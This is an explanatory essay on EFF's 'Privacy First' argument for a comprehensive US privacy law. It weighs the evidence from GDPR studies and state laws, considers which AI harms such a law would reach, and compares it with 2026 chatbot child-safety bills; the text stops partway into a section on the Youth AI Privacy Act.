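# EFF's "Privacy First" argument: privacy law as an answer to AI harms

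## What does "Privacy First" propose, and what is the reasoning?

"Privacy First" is a policy argument that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American nonprofit that campaigns and litigates over digital civil liberties, has made since 2023. It holds that legislators worried about online harms should start with one strong law on personal data, because many harms that look unrelated stem from companies recording what people do online and then using or selling the records. EFF (2023) announced the white paper making this argument, *Privacy First: A Better Way to Address Online Harms*, on 14 November 2023. Corynne McSherry, Mario Trujillo, Cindy Cohn and Thorin Klosowski wrote it, according to *Privacy first*, a December 2023 post on the blog Pluralistic by Cory Doctorow, a writer who also works with EFF.

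### The legal background

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, meaning one that covers personal data in general. Congress has passed narrower statutes. One covers medical information held by doctors and insurers, but not the same information in a fitness app. Another covers data about children under 13, and a third stops video services from revealing what their customers watch. A broader bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but went no further, and its 2024 successor never reached a committee vote, according to a January 2025 joint survey of privacy law by EPIC, a privacy group, and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. A third bill, the SECURE Data Act, followed in April 2026. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reported in September that experts saw almost no chance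 of any such law passing before the end of the year.

In the meantime, most American companies have followed what lawyers call notice and choice. Urban (2026), in *Governing Data*, traces this principle to a code of fair information practice that a federal advisory committee recommended in 1973. The full code included more requirements, such as limits on how much data an organization could gather. The American private sector reduced it to two steps, in which the company publishes a privacy policy and the customer accepts the terms or goes elsewhere.

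California went further than that in 2018, when its Consumer Privacy Act gave residents the right to see the data a business holds on them, have it deleted, and opt out of its sale. An opt-out rule lets a business process data until the person objects, whereas an opt-in rule requires the person's active agreement first. California voters strengthened the law in 2020. By August 2026, nearly half the states had general privacy laws. Solove (2026) finds in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that nearly all of these laws still rely on notice and choice, with opt-outs for targeted ads, profiling and the sale of data.

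Alongside these general laws, legislators were writing bills against particular harms, and EFF was responding to those bills. Several states had passed laws requiring websites to check users' ages. In Congress, the Kids Online Safety Act would have made platforms responsible for content harmful to minors, which EFF believed would mean filtering lawful speech. EFF considers both age-checking laws and laws like this one unconstitutional. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have made technology companies pay news outlets for linking to them. Other bills would have banned TikTok, broken large platforms' control of app stores and advertising, or protected only reproductive health data. EFF welcomed the health bill but thought it too narrow, because a prosecutor building an abortion case can use plenty of data that isn't normally considered health data.

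### The eight requirements

EFF's alternative is a single law with eight components.

1. No behavioral advertising. Companies may not aim ads at a person on the basis of that person's online behavior. EFF treats these ads as the engine of the whole system, because they give even a business that shows no ads a reason to gather data: it can sell the data to someone who does.
2. Data minimization. A company may process personal data only as strictly necessary to provide what the person asked for. A taxi app needs to know where to pick up its passenger. It does not need to sell a record of the trip.
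3. Opt-in consent, which must be informed, voluntary and specific. On Doctorow's gloss, a person who ignores a pop-up has refused.
4. User rights to see one's data, correct it, delete it, and carry it to another service. The last of these, portability, is also meant to help competitors.
5. No preemption, meaning that a federal law may not override stronger state laws. States could then respond to problems that Congress did not foresee.
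6. A private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law without waiting for a regulator. EFF wants damages at a preset level, so that people need not prove what a loss of privacy cost them in money, along with attorney fees and a ban on forcing claims into private arbitration.
7. No pay-for-privacy. A company may not charge more, or offer a worse service, to people who refuse to give up their data.
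8. No deceptive design. A company may not build screens that have the purpose or the substantial effect of impairing choice.

The last two protect the third, because without them websites can evade a consent requirement, as many did in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's comprehensive privacy law, took effect in May 2018, and regulators there hold that websites should get opt-in consent for tracking. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites research on what websites did. Most of those that asked for consent offered an "OK" button that accepted everything and a "More Options" button that led to the refusals, so in practice visitors had to opt out. Some loaded trackers before the visitor had chosen. A ban on deceptive design would forbid this.

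A company could still display the "refuse" option prominently but charge people for choosing it. Only those who could afford the charge would then be able to refuse, and everyone else's agreement would hardly be voluntary. "Privacy First" therefore proposes a ban on pay-for-privacy.

Even with both bans, people may have no way of knowing what they are agreeing to. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) cites a late-2019 count covering the five largest suppliers of consent pop-ups, in which the median pop-up sought permission for 315 companies at once and the market leader's nearly always covered 542. Nobody can give informed consent to 542 companies, even when the pop-up is honestly designed. The remedy therefore has to come from minimization and the advertising ban, which would remove the request for consent. Read literally, EFF's rules are cumulative, so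 consent could not authorize processing beyond what the service needs. But EFF is not quite consistent about this, since its discussion of journalism suggests that making behavioral ads truly opt-in would also remove much of the large platforms' advantage.

### The chain of reasoning

"Privacy First" argues that many online harms depend on stored personal data that someone can search, buy, steal or demand, and that behavioral advertising funds much of the collection. A law that bans this advertising and requires data minimization and consent would remove that funding and limit what companies may collect. Companies would then hold less data, and all the harms that depend on it should decrease without a separate statute for each.

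Doctorow also argues that parents, newspapers and people worried about foreign spies have each been too weak to change how the large platforms work. He says they would all gain from the same privacy law, and together they might be strong enough to get it passed.

The second step needs care because advertisers are not the only buyers. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund describe carmakers that sold driving records to data brokers (firms that buy and resell personal information). The brokers passed the records to insurers, who raised people's premiums. An advertising ban would not stop this trade, because it involves no ads, but data minimization would. The two rules are therefore less interchangeable than the slogan suggests.

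The argument is also stronger for some harms than for others, and foreign surveillance may be its best case. EFF argues that banning TikTok removes one collector but leaves the Chinese government free to buy or steal Americans' data from many others, whereas data minimization reduces what any government can get from any company. That seems right, though an app under a hostile government's influence would still hold the data it needed to run.

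EFF's argument applies less well to harms to children. Its reasoning is strong on manipulative ads, because without behavioral advertising a company has much less reason to build a profile of a child's weaknesses. But many parents worry more about the feed itself and what hours of it do to a teenager. Whether data minimization would limit the feed depends on whether a personalized stream of videos counts as what the user "asked for", and the eight requirements do not settle that. EFF concedes that the causes of depression and eating disorders are complex and disputed among researchers.

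To help journalism, "Privacy First" proposes replacing behavioral advertising with contextual advertising, which is matched to the page rather than the reader, such as an ad for running shoes beside an article on marathons. EFF expects this to help publishers recover some revenue from intermediaries, which by its account take about half of every advertising dollar, because a newspaper knows its own articles better than anyone else does, even if Google may know far more about its readers. EFF similarly argues that the largest platforms won their position by collecting the most data earliest, so taking away the use of that data and letting users move their accounts elsewhere would give newcomers a chance to compete.

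EFF says that privacy legislation "won't fix everything". Children may still see things they should not, new firms will still face well-funded rivals, and governments will still have ways to watch people directly. Doctorow calls the approach "privacy first," not "just privacy". EFF is therefore arguing that a privacy law would do more good across more problems than the bills on offer. It does not estimate how much any of the harms would shrink.

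### Evidence from advertising markets

The steps about publishers and platforms are the easiest to check, because they predict movements of money and market share.

The evidence on how publishers would fare is limited. EFF reports that at least one news organization earned more after it switched to contextual ads, but Johnson and colleagues cite research in which ad prices fell by half when an ad came without a cookie identifier, the tag that lets advertisers recognize the same browser on different sites. Neither result is enough to predict the effect of a general ban. The news organization may be unusual, and prices halved in a market where advertisers could instead spend their money on readers they could track. A ban would remove that option, so the price of contextual ads might well recover, though no one knows by how much. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund cite a study by Seedtag and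 Nielsen that found contextual ads raised consumers' interest by 32%, but Seedtag sells contextual advertising, and greater interest doesn't necessarily mean more revenue.

Publishers have been wary. MediaPost's *Ban On Targeting Would Boost Newspapers, Promote Kids Safety, Advocacy Group Says*, a news article on the white paper, reports that a year earlier the main trade group for American newspapers and magazines had told regulators that small and mid-size publishers rely on programmatic advertising, the automated sale of ad space. EFF also mentions Apple, which had begun requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people, but gives no figures on how this affected Facebook, publishers or anyone else.

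The evidence on competition is better, and it is awkward for EFF. Throughout 2018, Johnson and colleagues repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites through a connection that made them look like a French user. They recorded which outside technology companies ("vendors") each site used for tasks such as placing ads and measuring visits. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2023, reports that sites used 15% fewer vendors one week after enforcement of the GDPR began. Sites tended to drop small vendors and keep large ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook accounting for much of the increase. Visitors' answers to consent requests did not explain the change. The websites chose which vendors to keep, and a site worried about its legal exposure keeps the partner it trusts most, which is usually the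 biggest.

By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their starting levels, although advertising vendors remained 6.3% more concentrated. The researchers trust their short-run numbers more than the later ones because they lacked a clean comparison group and vendor use had already been growing for years.

Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 publishers for 32 months and compared those subject to the GDPR with those that were not. Tracking grew in both groups but grew less under the GDPR, by about four trackers per publisher, or 14.79%. The law had little effect on advertising trackers, the kind EFF cares most about. Even less changed in phone apps. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of Android apps in the UK, found no large effect on the spread of tracking, with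 Google and Facebook still dominant. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, reports that the largest firms gained share in advertising and analytics while small ones lost ground, but it relies partly on Johnson and colleagues, so it is not fully independent evidence.

None of this supports the general idea that privacy rules weaken dominant firms. If anything, a rule that makes it risky for companies to share data with each other favors the companies that already have the most data of their own. EFF can fairly point out that the GDPR let behavioral advertising continue wherever a site could show consent or another legal ground, and that regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. It could also argue that a ban on behavioral advertising, unlike limits on sharing, would restrict how Google and Facebook use their own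 records. That may be true, but EFF's case on competition then depends on the advertising ban, and the European data cannot confirm it because the GDPR contained no such ban.

### How far state laws fall short

American states have not tested the proposal either, because no state has enacted anything close to it. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded the 19 general privacy laws that states had passed by December 2024. California scored highest with a B+ (69 points), Maryland got a B-, and nine states failed, with Iowa last at 4 points. Both groups are advocates, and they graded the laws against the provisions they want, which partly overlap with EFF's. They gave no points for consent, and a law could score 100 without banning behavioral ads because a ban earned only bonus points.

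Set against EFF's list, leaving out preemption, which concerns federal law, the state laws look like this:

| EFF's requirement | What state laws provide |
|---|---|
| No behavioral ads | Mostly an opt-out; Maryland, Delaware and Connecticut ban targeted ads to minors |
| Data minimization | Real limits on collection only in California and Maryland; elsewhere companies may collect for any purpose they disclose |
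| Opt-in consent | In most states, for sensitive data only |
| User rights | Nearly everywhere, though Iowa has no right to correct data |
| Private right of action | Only in California, and only over data breaches |
| No pay-for-privacy | Partial limits, such as California's rule against coercive financial incentives |
| No deceptive design | Strong in Colorado; some other states treat consent as invalid if a company got it by trickery |

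States have given users rights that cost companies little because few people ever use them. They have mostly not passed rules that would reduce data collection or let people sue.

Lobbying explains much of this. An Amazon lobbyist gave Virginia's sponsor the bill that became that state's law in 2021. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund gave Virginia an F, along with Kentucky, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, which they count among the states that then adopted versions of Virginia's law.

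States have kept passing privacy laws since the grades came out, largely on the same pattern. Louisiana's law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets people opt out of targeted ads, the sale of their data and some profiling, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a law firm's briefing from November 2026. New laws in Oklahoma and Alabama also take effect in 2027. Vermont's governor vetoed a much tougher bill in 2024. The state has now enacted a law that Quinlan calls more expansive than the other three states' laws, but MediaPost's *Vermont Passes Opt-Out Privacy Bill* (2026) describes its rule on targeted ads as a right to reject them.

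*A New Model for State Privacy Legislation* (Fitzgerald and Schwartz, 2025) presents a compromise bill from EPIC and Consumer Reports that does less than EFF proposes. The bill includes strict data minimization and a right to sue all but small businesses. It would ban tracking across websites by default but let a company use its own customers' data for most kinds of advertising, and Google and Facebook have more of that data than anyone.

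## Which AI harms would such a law reach, and which would it miss?

EFF wrote very little about AI in "Privacy First". Three short paragraphs deal with generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound). The only problem EFF calls urgent there is that companies were training these systems on private information collected from customers. Its remedy is data minimization and consent. On bias in AI systems, EFF's summary has only the words "Same answer", after a passage on foreign spying that recommends collecting less data and giving people control over it. Otherwise EFF mostly urges restraint. It accepts that artists and people worried about misinformation have legitimate concerns, but warns legislators not to rush into expanding copyright or criminalizing deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people).

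EFF gave a fuller account in a July 2023 post, four months before the white paper. The post urged legislators to regulate harmful uses of generative AI rather than the tool itself. It recommended a general privacy law to address concerns about personal information. For misinformation, it said legislators should first see whether prosecutors and courts could make better use of existing fraud and defamation law. EFF's *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a two-page brief for Congress from the same month, also supported regulating automated decisions in employment, housing and criminal justice.

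EFF never claimed that a privacy law alone could deal with AI. How much such a law would help with each harm depends on how much that harm relies on personal data, which varies widely.

### Training on customers' data

Suppose a woman pastes her medical history into a chatbot and asks for a letter to her insurer. Minimization allows the company to process the history, which it must do to write the letter, but forbids it from training its next model on the history. EFF's test is what is "strictly necessary", and the company could write this letter without that training. This holds even if, as the company could argue, she wants a good chatbot and training on chats produces better ones.

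EFF is inconsistent about consent, so it is less clear whether the law would allow the training if she agreed to it. On the strict reading, her agreement would not be enough. But EFF also says its approach would give people a say over how companies use their private data, which suggests she could allow it.

Either version would change the industry. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American AI developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept the chats indefinitely, and four seemed to train on children's chats. These findings are tentative because the policies often left out essential information. In 2025, Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train on conversations with its chatbot Claude unless the customer opted out (Stanford University, 2025).

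American law mostly permits such changes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, Solove (2025) describes how Zoom, the video-call company, rewrote its privacy notice in 2023 to claim the right to use certain customer data for any purpose, including AI training. Zoom backed down after a public outcry, but no law required it to.

The rules need to take effect before training, because a right to delete one's data does much less afterwards. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024) cites research showing that models can memorize personal data and reproduce it for other users. Deleting the original record does not remove what the model has memorized, and Solove notes that orders to destroy a model are difficult to carry out. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that even the original chats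 can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them if they were selected for human review.

EFF's proposed ban on behavioral advertising would also affect chatbots. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on two of its plans, with personalization on by default, according to IAPP. The data can be very intimate. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a study of five chatbots, describes people confiding health symptoms, legal strategies and emotional distress to services that have no duty comparable to professional secrecy. An ad chosen from a user's past chats is clearly behavioral. An ad for running shoes below a question about marathons looks contextual, but it is matched to text the user wrote herself. EFF warned in 2023 that advertisers would try to stretch the definition of contextual ads, and chatbots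 make that easy.

A strict rule would also have drawbacks, probably the most serious in medicine. In a statement to a House task force on AI, Huddleston (2024), who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that minimization may look like good practice for the internet but could disrupt AI, which depends on large amounts of data. She said accurate medical models may need more data, some of it sensitive. A private clinic can treat a patient without training a diagnostic model on her scans, so EFF's rule, read literally, would forbid the training even if she wanted to contribute. This is a good reason to let specific opt-in consent authorize training. King and Meinhardt add that engineers can sometimes meet minimization rules without losing performance, for example through federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without pooling their raw data.

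Huddleston's evidence from Europe is weaker. She says Meta, Google and ChatGPT faced delays there over matters such as consent and deletion, rather than inherent violations of privacy. But consent and deletion are central to privacy law, and one news report she cites has a headline about the Italian regulator's finding that ChatGPT had breached privacy rules. Delaying a product's launch also does much less harm than making a medical model impossible to build.

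### Data from public pages

Developers also train on the writing and photographs of people who were never their customers, which they collect by scraping (using software to copy web pages in bulk). Taken literally, EFF's rules would forbid much of this. A blogger hasn't asked the developer for anything or agreed to anything, so the developer would have no basis for processing the personal details on her blog.

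EFF evidently doesn't want that result. In its brief for Congress, EFF said that the First Amendment protects scraping publicly available data, and in the white paper it objects only to training on customers' private information. EFF's law would presumably need an exception for public pages, but the eight requirements don't include one.

Such an exception would leave a large gap. Solove's example is Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool by copying billions of photographs from social media and other sites without permission. He argues that scrapers ignore nearly every accepted privacy principle. People who post something publicly still rely on obscurity, he says, because the facts about them are scattered and hard to find until someone gathers them. He wants the law to protect that obscurity and to make websites guard their users' data against scrapers.

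State privacy laws mostly don't cover publicly available information. Solove reports that, as of 2024, California, Utah and Virginia all exempted it and defined it broadly, while Colorado exempted only government records and information that people had themselves made available to the general public. The GDPR has no general exemption for public data, so a developer in Europe would probably have to argue that its "legitimate interest" in the data outweighs the rights of the people concerned. Solove thinks it is far from certain that this argument would succeed.

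He also acknowledges the case for scraping. Journalists and researchers use it to investigate large platforms. A strict consent rule could also protect the largest companies from competition, because a company with a billion users can ask them all for consent, while a small developer has few users and depends on data from elsewhere.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, takes almost the opposite view of what privacy law does to competition. In *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, her July 2024 testimony to a Senate committee, she said minimization would curb those companies' power as well as protect privacy. Google could train models on data from YouTube, Gmail and Google Drive, which no newcomer can match. A rule confining data to the purpose a company collected it for would stop Google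 from combining that data. Kak also stressed that such a rule applies whether or not users click "agree".

Kak and Solove can both be right, because they are talking about different data. Limits on reusing customers' data hurt the companies with the most customers, while limits on scraping hurt companies with few. EFF's position restricts reuse and protects scraping, so it should favor newcomers. This is a better argument about competition than the one EFF makes about advertising. It may weaken with time because, as Kak notes, websites have begun to restrict access to public data or sell it in expensive deals, which newcomers may not be able to afford. A new rule also would not by itself take away the models that large companies have already trained.

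### Biased decisions

An employer may screen applicants with an automated decision system, which is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people. If the employer buys a profile of an applicant's purchases, movements and probable health from a data broker, minimization would forbid this because she never asked for it. But minimization would let the software score the application she sent, since she wants the employer to read it.

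That may be enough to produce a biased result. In a hypothetical example, 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job. A certain postcode is home to 80 applicants from group A and 20 from group B. The hiring software favors this postcode because the employer's past hires tended to live there. If it selects everyone with that postcode, it picks 80% of group A and 20% of group B, even though nobody has recorded the applicants' groups.

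A regulator might rule that the employer does not need postcodes. The software could still find similar patterns in the applicant's school, hobbies or previous employers, and an employer can hardly judge an application without looking at the applicant's work history. Solove cites the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that removing race or religion from the data will remove it from the results. Amazon once tried to build a hiring algorithm for technical jobs and found that it strongly favored men because the company had trained it on ten years of its own hiring records.

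EFF concedes much of this in the body of the white paper, which is more careful than the summary's "Same answer". It says that collecting less data makes it harder, "though not impossible", to target people by protected characteristics. It also calls rigorous enforcement of civil rights law "a necessary backbone" against open discrimination and disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but harms one group much more than others. The postcode rule is a case of disparate impact. Even after privacy law took away the purchased profile, civil rights law would have to deal with what the software does with the remaining data.

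EFF's wording would help with inferences drawn from data a company already holds, a problem that many existing laws miss. Solove recalls how the retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products to work out which customers were pregnant. A law that limits only the *collection* of data might not prevent this, because Target already had the purchase records. EFF would limit *processing*, and Target did not need to predict pregnancies to sell those products.

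Several writers would add rules about the decisions themselves. Solove wants the law to examine whether a decision is fair in substance, since procedural requirements are easy to satisfy without changing anything. The GDPR, for example, restricts only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a company can avoid the restriction by involving a person. Kak wants companies to assess, before releasing a system, whether it will harm particular groups, but she cautions that such assessments can become a formality.

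King and Meinhardt predict that the principles in existing privacy laws will have an "implicit, but limited" effect on AI. They propose opt-in data collection, scrutiny of where training data comes from, and intermediaries that could manage people's data choices for them. EFF already demands opt-in collection, so this criticism applies more to the GDPR and California's law than to "Privacy First", but the other two proposals would be additions. King and Meinhardt also doubt that a right to opt out of automated decisions would help everyone, because an applicant who opts out may get a human reviewer who is even more biased.

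EFF's *Smart AI Policy Means Examing Its Real Harms and Benefits* (2026) goes further than the white paper, arguing that AI should never play a part in decisions about arrest, deportation, foster care or access to important government benefits. EFF says that a system trained on biased records will reproduce the bias, and that involving a human in the decision does not fix this. This ban on certain uses would apply even if the government held every record lawfully and for a good reason.

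### Testing for bias

Minimization can also make bias harder to find. In the invented example, the employer's records show that the software selected 100 people out of 200, all from the same postcode, but they don't show the gap between 80% and 20%. Finding that gap requires knowing which applicants belong to group A and which to group B. If the groups are racial or religious, this is the kind of information that privacy laws protect most closely.

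The employer doesn't need to know an applicant's race to consider her application, so on a literal reading EFF's rule would forbid the employer from asking. Her consent might not make asking legal, for the same reason it might not permit training on her chats. An auditor could instead guess people's race from names and addresses, but that would mean inferring sensitive facts about people who never disclosed them, and some guesses would be wrong.

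Huddleston also says that developers can often reduce bias when building systems by using larger and more diverse datasets. That is true of some errors, such as those of a medical model trained on too few patients from one group. It would not help much in the hiring example, where more records of the same employer's past decisions would only reinforce the software's existing preference. The case for collecting sensitive data is therefore stronger for testing than for training in general.

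Some existing laws handle the conflict by making an exception. US lending rules have long barred lenders from asking most applicants about their race, but they let a lender ask when it is testing its own decisions for discrimination. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they protect the data and delete it afterwards. EFF's eight requirements include no such exception. A legislature could easily add one, but without it a strict privacy law could make EFF's "necessary backbone" harder to enforce.

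### Harms that need little or no data about the victim

A deepfake usually requires a photograph or recording of its victim, but one public picture may be enough. The person who misuses it is often an individual rather than a company with a database. Solove describes sexual deepfakes, mostly of women, and a phone call in which supposed kidnappers used AI to imitate a daughter's voice begging her mother for help and demanded a million dollars. Data minimization would do little to prevent such harms unless it removed every public image and recording. Solove thinks privacy law should make the creators of AI tools responsible for restricting harmful uses, but his idea of privacy law is much broader than EFF's rules on data.

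False answers depend even less on records. When ChatGPT accused a law professor of sexual harassment, it made the accusation up rather than leaking a damaging fact from a file. The professor could turn to defamation law, as EFF's 2023 post suggests, though lawsuits are slow and expensive. Invented medical advice may harm a person who follows it even if the company knows nothing about her.

Privacy law would help least against cyberattacks that use powerful models. Solove notes that AI can help attackers find weaknesses in software and write malware, and the UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for these abilities. Finding a flaw in a company's software does not require personal data. If the company had collected less data about its customers, intruders would have less to steal, as Kak points out, but they could still shut down its systems.

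In its 2023 post, EFF asked legislators to check whether the harms they feared were documented or speculative, and dismissed much of the talk of catastrophe as hype. For cyberattacks, tests like the institute's can help answer that question. EFF also opposed controls on the models themselves, arguing that licensing would burden small developers far more than large ones and that government control over who may build such tools would threaten free expression. Tests cannot settle those objections. But the objections are only to controls on models, and a privacy law does not provide an alternative remedy.

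Harms that a privacy law misses could be left to other laws. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Stout (2025) advised a House working group that a general privacy law should come first, followed by separate, narrower AI laws for particular industries. He argued that financial regulators understand automated lending and health authorities understand diagnostic software, whereas broad definitions of AI can cover ordinary spreadsheets.

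Stout, much like EFF, would pass a privacy law before any AI laws, and he too wants it to apply to every technology in the same way. But he also wants Congress to override state laws on automated decisions, and EFF opposes such preemption. Congress might pass his privacy law, with preemption included, and then fail to agree on any AI laws. The applicants from group B would then lose whatever protection their state had given them against the postcode rule.

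## Is privacy law better than rules on what chatbots say and who may use them?

In 2026 Congress worked on several bills that would regulate chatbots directly, mostly to protect children. Some would limit how chatbots behave, and others would limit who can use them. EFF opposed the main ones and argued that a comprehensive privacy law would protect more people with less harm to free speech.

EFF objects to rules on harmful content because somebody has to decide what counts as harm. In EFF's view, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would leave that decision to the state attorneys general who enforce its duty of care toward minors. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, argues that platforms afraid of liability might shut down forums where people with eating disorders or addictions help each other.

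Rules that protect only minors raise a different problem, because a service can't apply them without knowing which users are minors. EFF expects services to respond by checking every user's age before granting access, so adults would also have to show ID, scan their faces or share bank records. The service or its contractor would then hold new sensitive data. A privacy law that covers everyone avoids this problem because companies can comply without knowing users' ages.

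EFF also argued in 2023 that its approach was legally safer because courts were blocking age-verification laws, while a well-written privacy law could survive constitutional review. The first point is weaker now, since courts have let some age-verification laws take effect.

### What the Supreme Court has decided

When "Privacy First" came out, a federal judge had blocked a Texas law that required pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. At the end of that year EFF reported that the challenges it supported in Texas and Arkansas had "so far been successful". An appeals court then sided with Texas, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court did too, six to three, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

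The justices disagreed mainly about how strictly to test the law. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because a state must show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the law serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that states may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene by the standards for minors, and that this power includes requiring age checks. Adults have a right to see the material but, in the majority's view, no right to avoid proving their age first.

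This reasoning depends on the kind of speech involved. Minors have no constitutional right to the pornography the Texas law covers, but they do have a right to most of what a chatbot produces, such as algebra help or a ghost story. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. *Paxton* did not overrule that decision or settle how courts should treat an age gate in front of speech that is lawful for all ages.

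It also did not decide how far an age-check law can reach beyond sites that specialize in pornography. The Texas law applies only if more than a third of a site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. The SCREEN Act, a Senate bill on pornography, had no such threshold as introduced, and EFF says it would cover nearly any service hosting a single sexually explicit item.

EFF's letter says courts have largely blocked "age appropriate design" laws in states including California, Texas and Arkansas, but it does not mention the loss in Texas. Its Texas footnote cites EFF's own 2023 brief in *Free Speech Coalition v. Colmenero*, an earlier name for the *Paxton* case. Of the three states' footnotes, only California's cites a ruling against a design code.

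Privacy laws can also conflict with the First Amendment. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling a doctor's prescribing records for use in drug marketing without the doctor's consent. Data companies had been buying these records and selling reports to drug makers, whose sales staff used them to tailor their pitches. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), again by six to three. The law singled out marketers, since researchers could still use the same records. The majority also said that creating and sharing information is speech, which gives companies an argument against almost any limit on data.

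EFF responds to such challenges by arguing that privacy laws can be constitutional if they regulate the commercial processing of data that is private and not a matter of public concern, and if they are tailored to interests such as privacy, security and preventing discrimination. *Sorrell* does not rule out such laws. The majority suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had protected the records generally and allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, which sounds much like data minimization.

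EFF's proposed ban on behavioral advertising is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it singles out marketing among the uses of data. Courts protect advertising less than other speech and might uphold the ban, but EFF can't count on that. Privacy law's legal advantage over age checks is therefore smaller than it looked in 2023, though privacy law probably still has an advantage over age checks for ordinary conversation.

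### What age checks have done so far

EFF's letter cites breaches at Discord, a chat platform, and at a company that checks ages for other businesses. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers who broke into a contractor's systems may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, many of them submitted to appeal decisions about the users' ages. The danger of such leaks is real, though two incidents can't establish how often they happen.

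There is also some evidence that people evade age checks. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) studied Google searches in states that had passed age-check laws for pornography. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for a large rival that did not comply rose by nearly as much. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by about a quarter. The data cannot distinguish children from adults who didn't want to show ID, so it provides little evidence of how many children the laws kept out.

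Face scans don't require ID, but they are imprecise. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, cites a 99.3% success rate for 13- to 17-year-olds at Yoti, a large supplier. That figure measures how often Yoti's software recognizes these teenagers as under 25. A service that blocked everyone the software judged to be under 25 would also stop many adults in their early twenties, who would then need another way to prove their age.

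### The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act

The GUARD Act, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, fits EFF's warning best because it requires an age gate outright. It would ban minors from using AI companions, chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and require companies offering them to verify that users are adults. The bill would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026).

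The first version would have required age checks for nearly all chatbots. After the sponsors narrowed it, EFF acknowledged the improvement but still objected that the permitted checks depend on a person's real-world identity. Millions of Americans, it noted, lack current ID or an account at a major bank. EFF also objected to fines of up to $250,000 per violation, which might lead small developers to shut out teenagers. A family that wanted an isolated teenager to practice conversation with a companion chatbot would still face significant hurdles.

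EFF's worry that the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) might cover an empathetic customer-service bot is weaker. The bill's definition requires a simulated relationship or emotional interaction and excludes bots that can respond only within a narrow purpose. But a shop's bot that runs on a general model and can chat about anything might not qualify for that exclusion.

The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, relies on parents instead. Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account, and teenagers would need verified parental consent. According to Cruz's summary in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the bill would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. Companies would have to refer suicidal minors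 to crisis services and tell their parents if there is a family account.

EFF objects mainly to the monitoring. Companies would have to offer parents a "full record" of a teenager's conversations and tools for analyzing them, and EFF expects hackers and lawyers to seek these archives too. It points out that no law requires parental permission before a 17-year-old borrows a library book. ITIF is also concerned about monitoring and notes that some teenagers ask chatbots about sexuality or health because they don't feel safe raising these subjects at home. EFF's criticism is persuasive, since a bill meant to protect children would have companies keep records of their most private conversations.

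The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026. On 5 August the Commerce Committee approved KOSA, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act by voice vote. It also backed the SCREEN Act 15 to 13, but must vote again because too few senators attended in person. The three chatbot bills have no recorded action since committee approval. The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, in June. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, describes the Senate bills' prospects in the House as uncertain. Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

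### Why EFF and EPIC disagree about the Youth AI Privacy Act

EFF urged the committee to reject Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, even though the bill looks much more like something EFF would support. It would stop companies from using minors' chats to train models, profiling their personalities or showing them ads. EPIC endorsed the bill, calling it "privacy-first" in a statement that Straight Arrow's *The privacy paradox* quotes.

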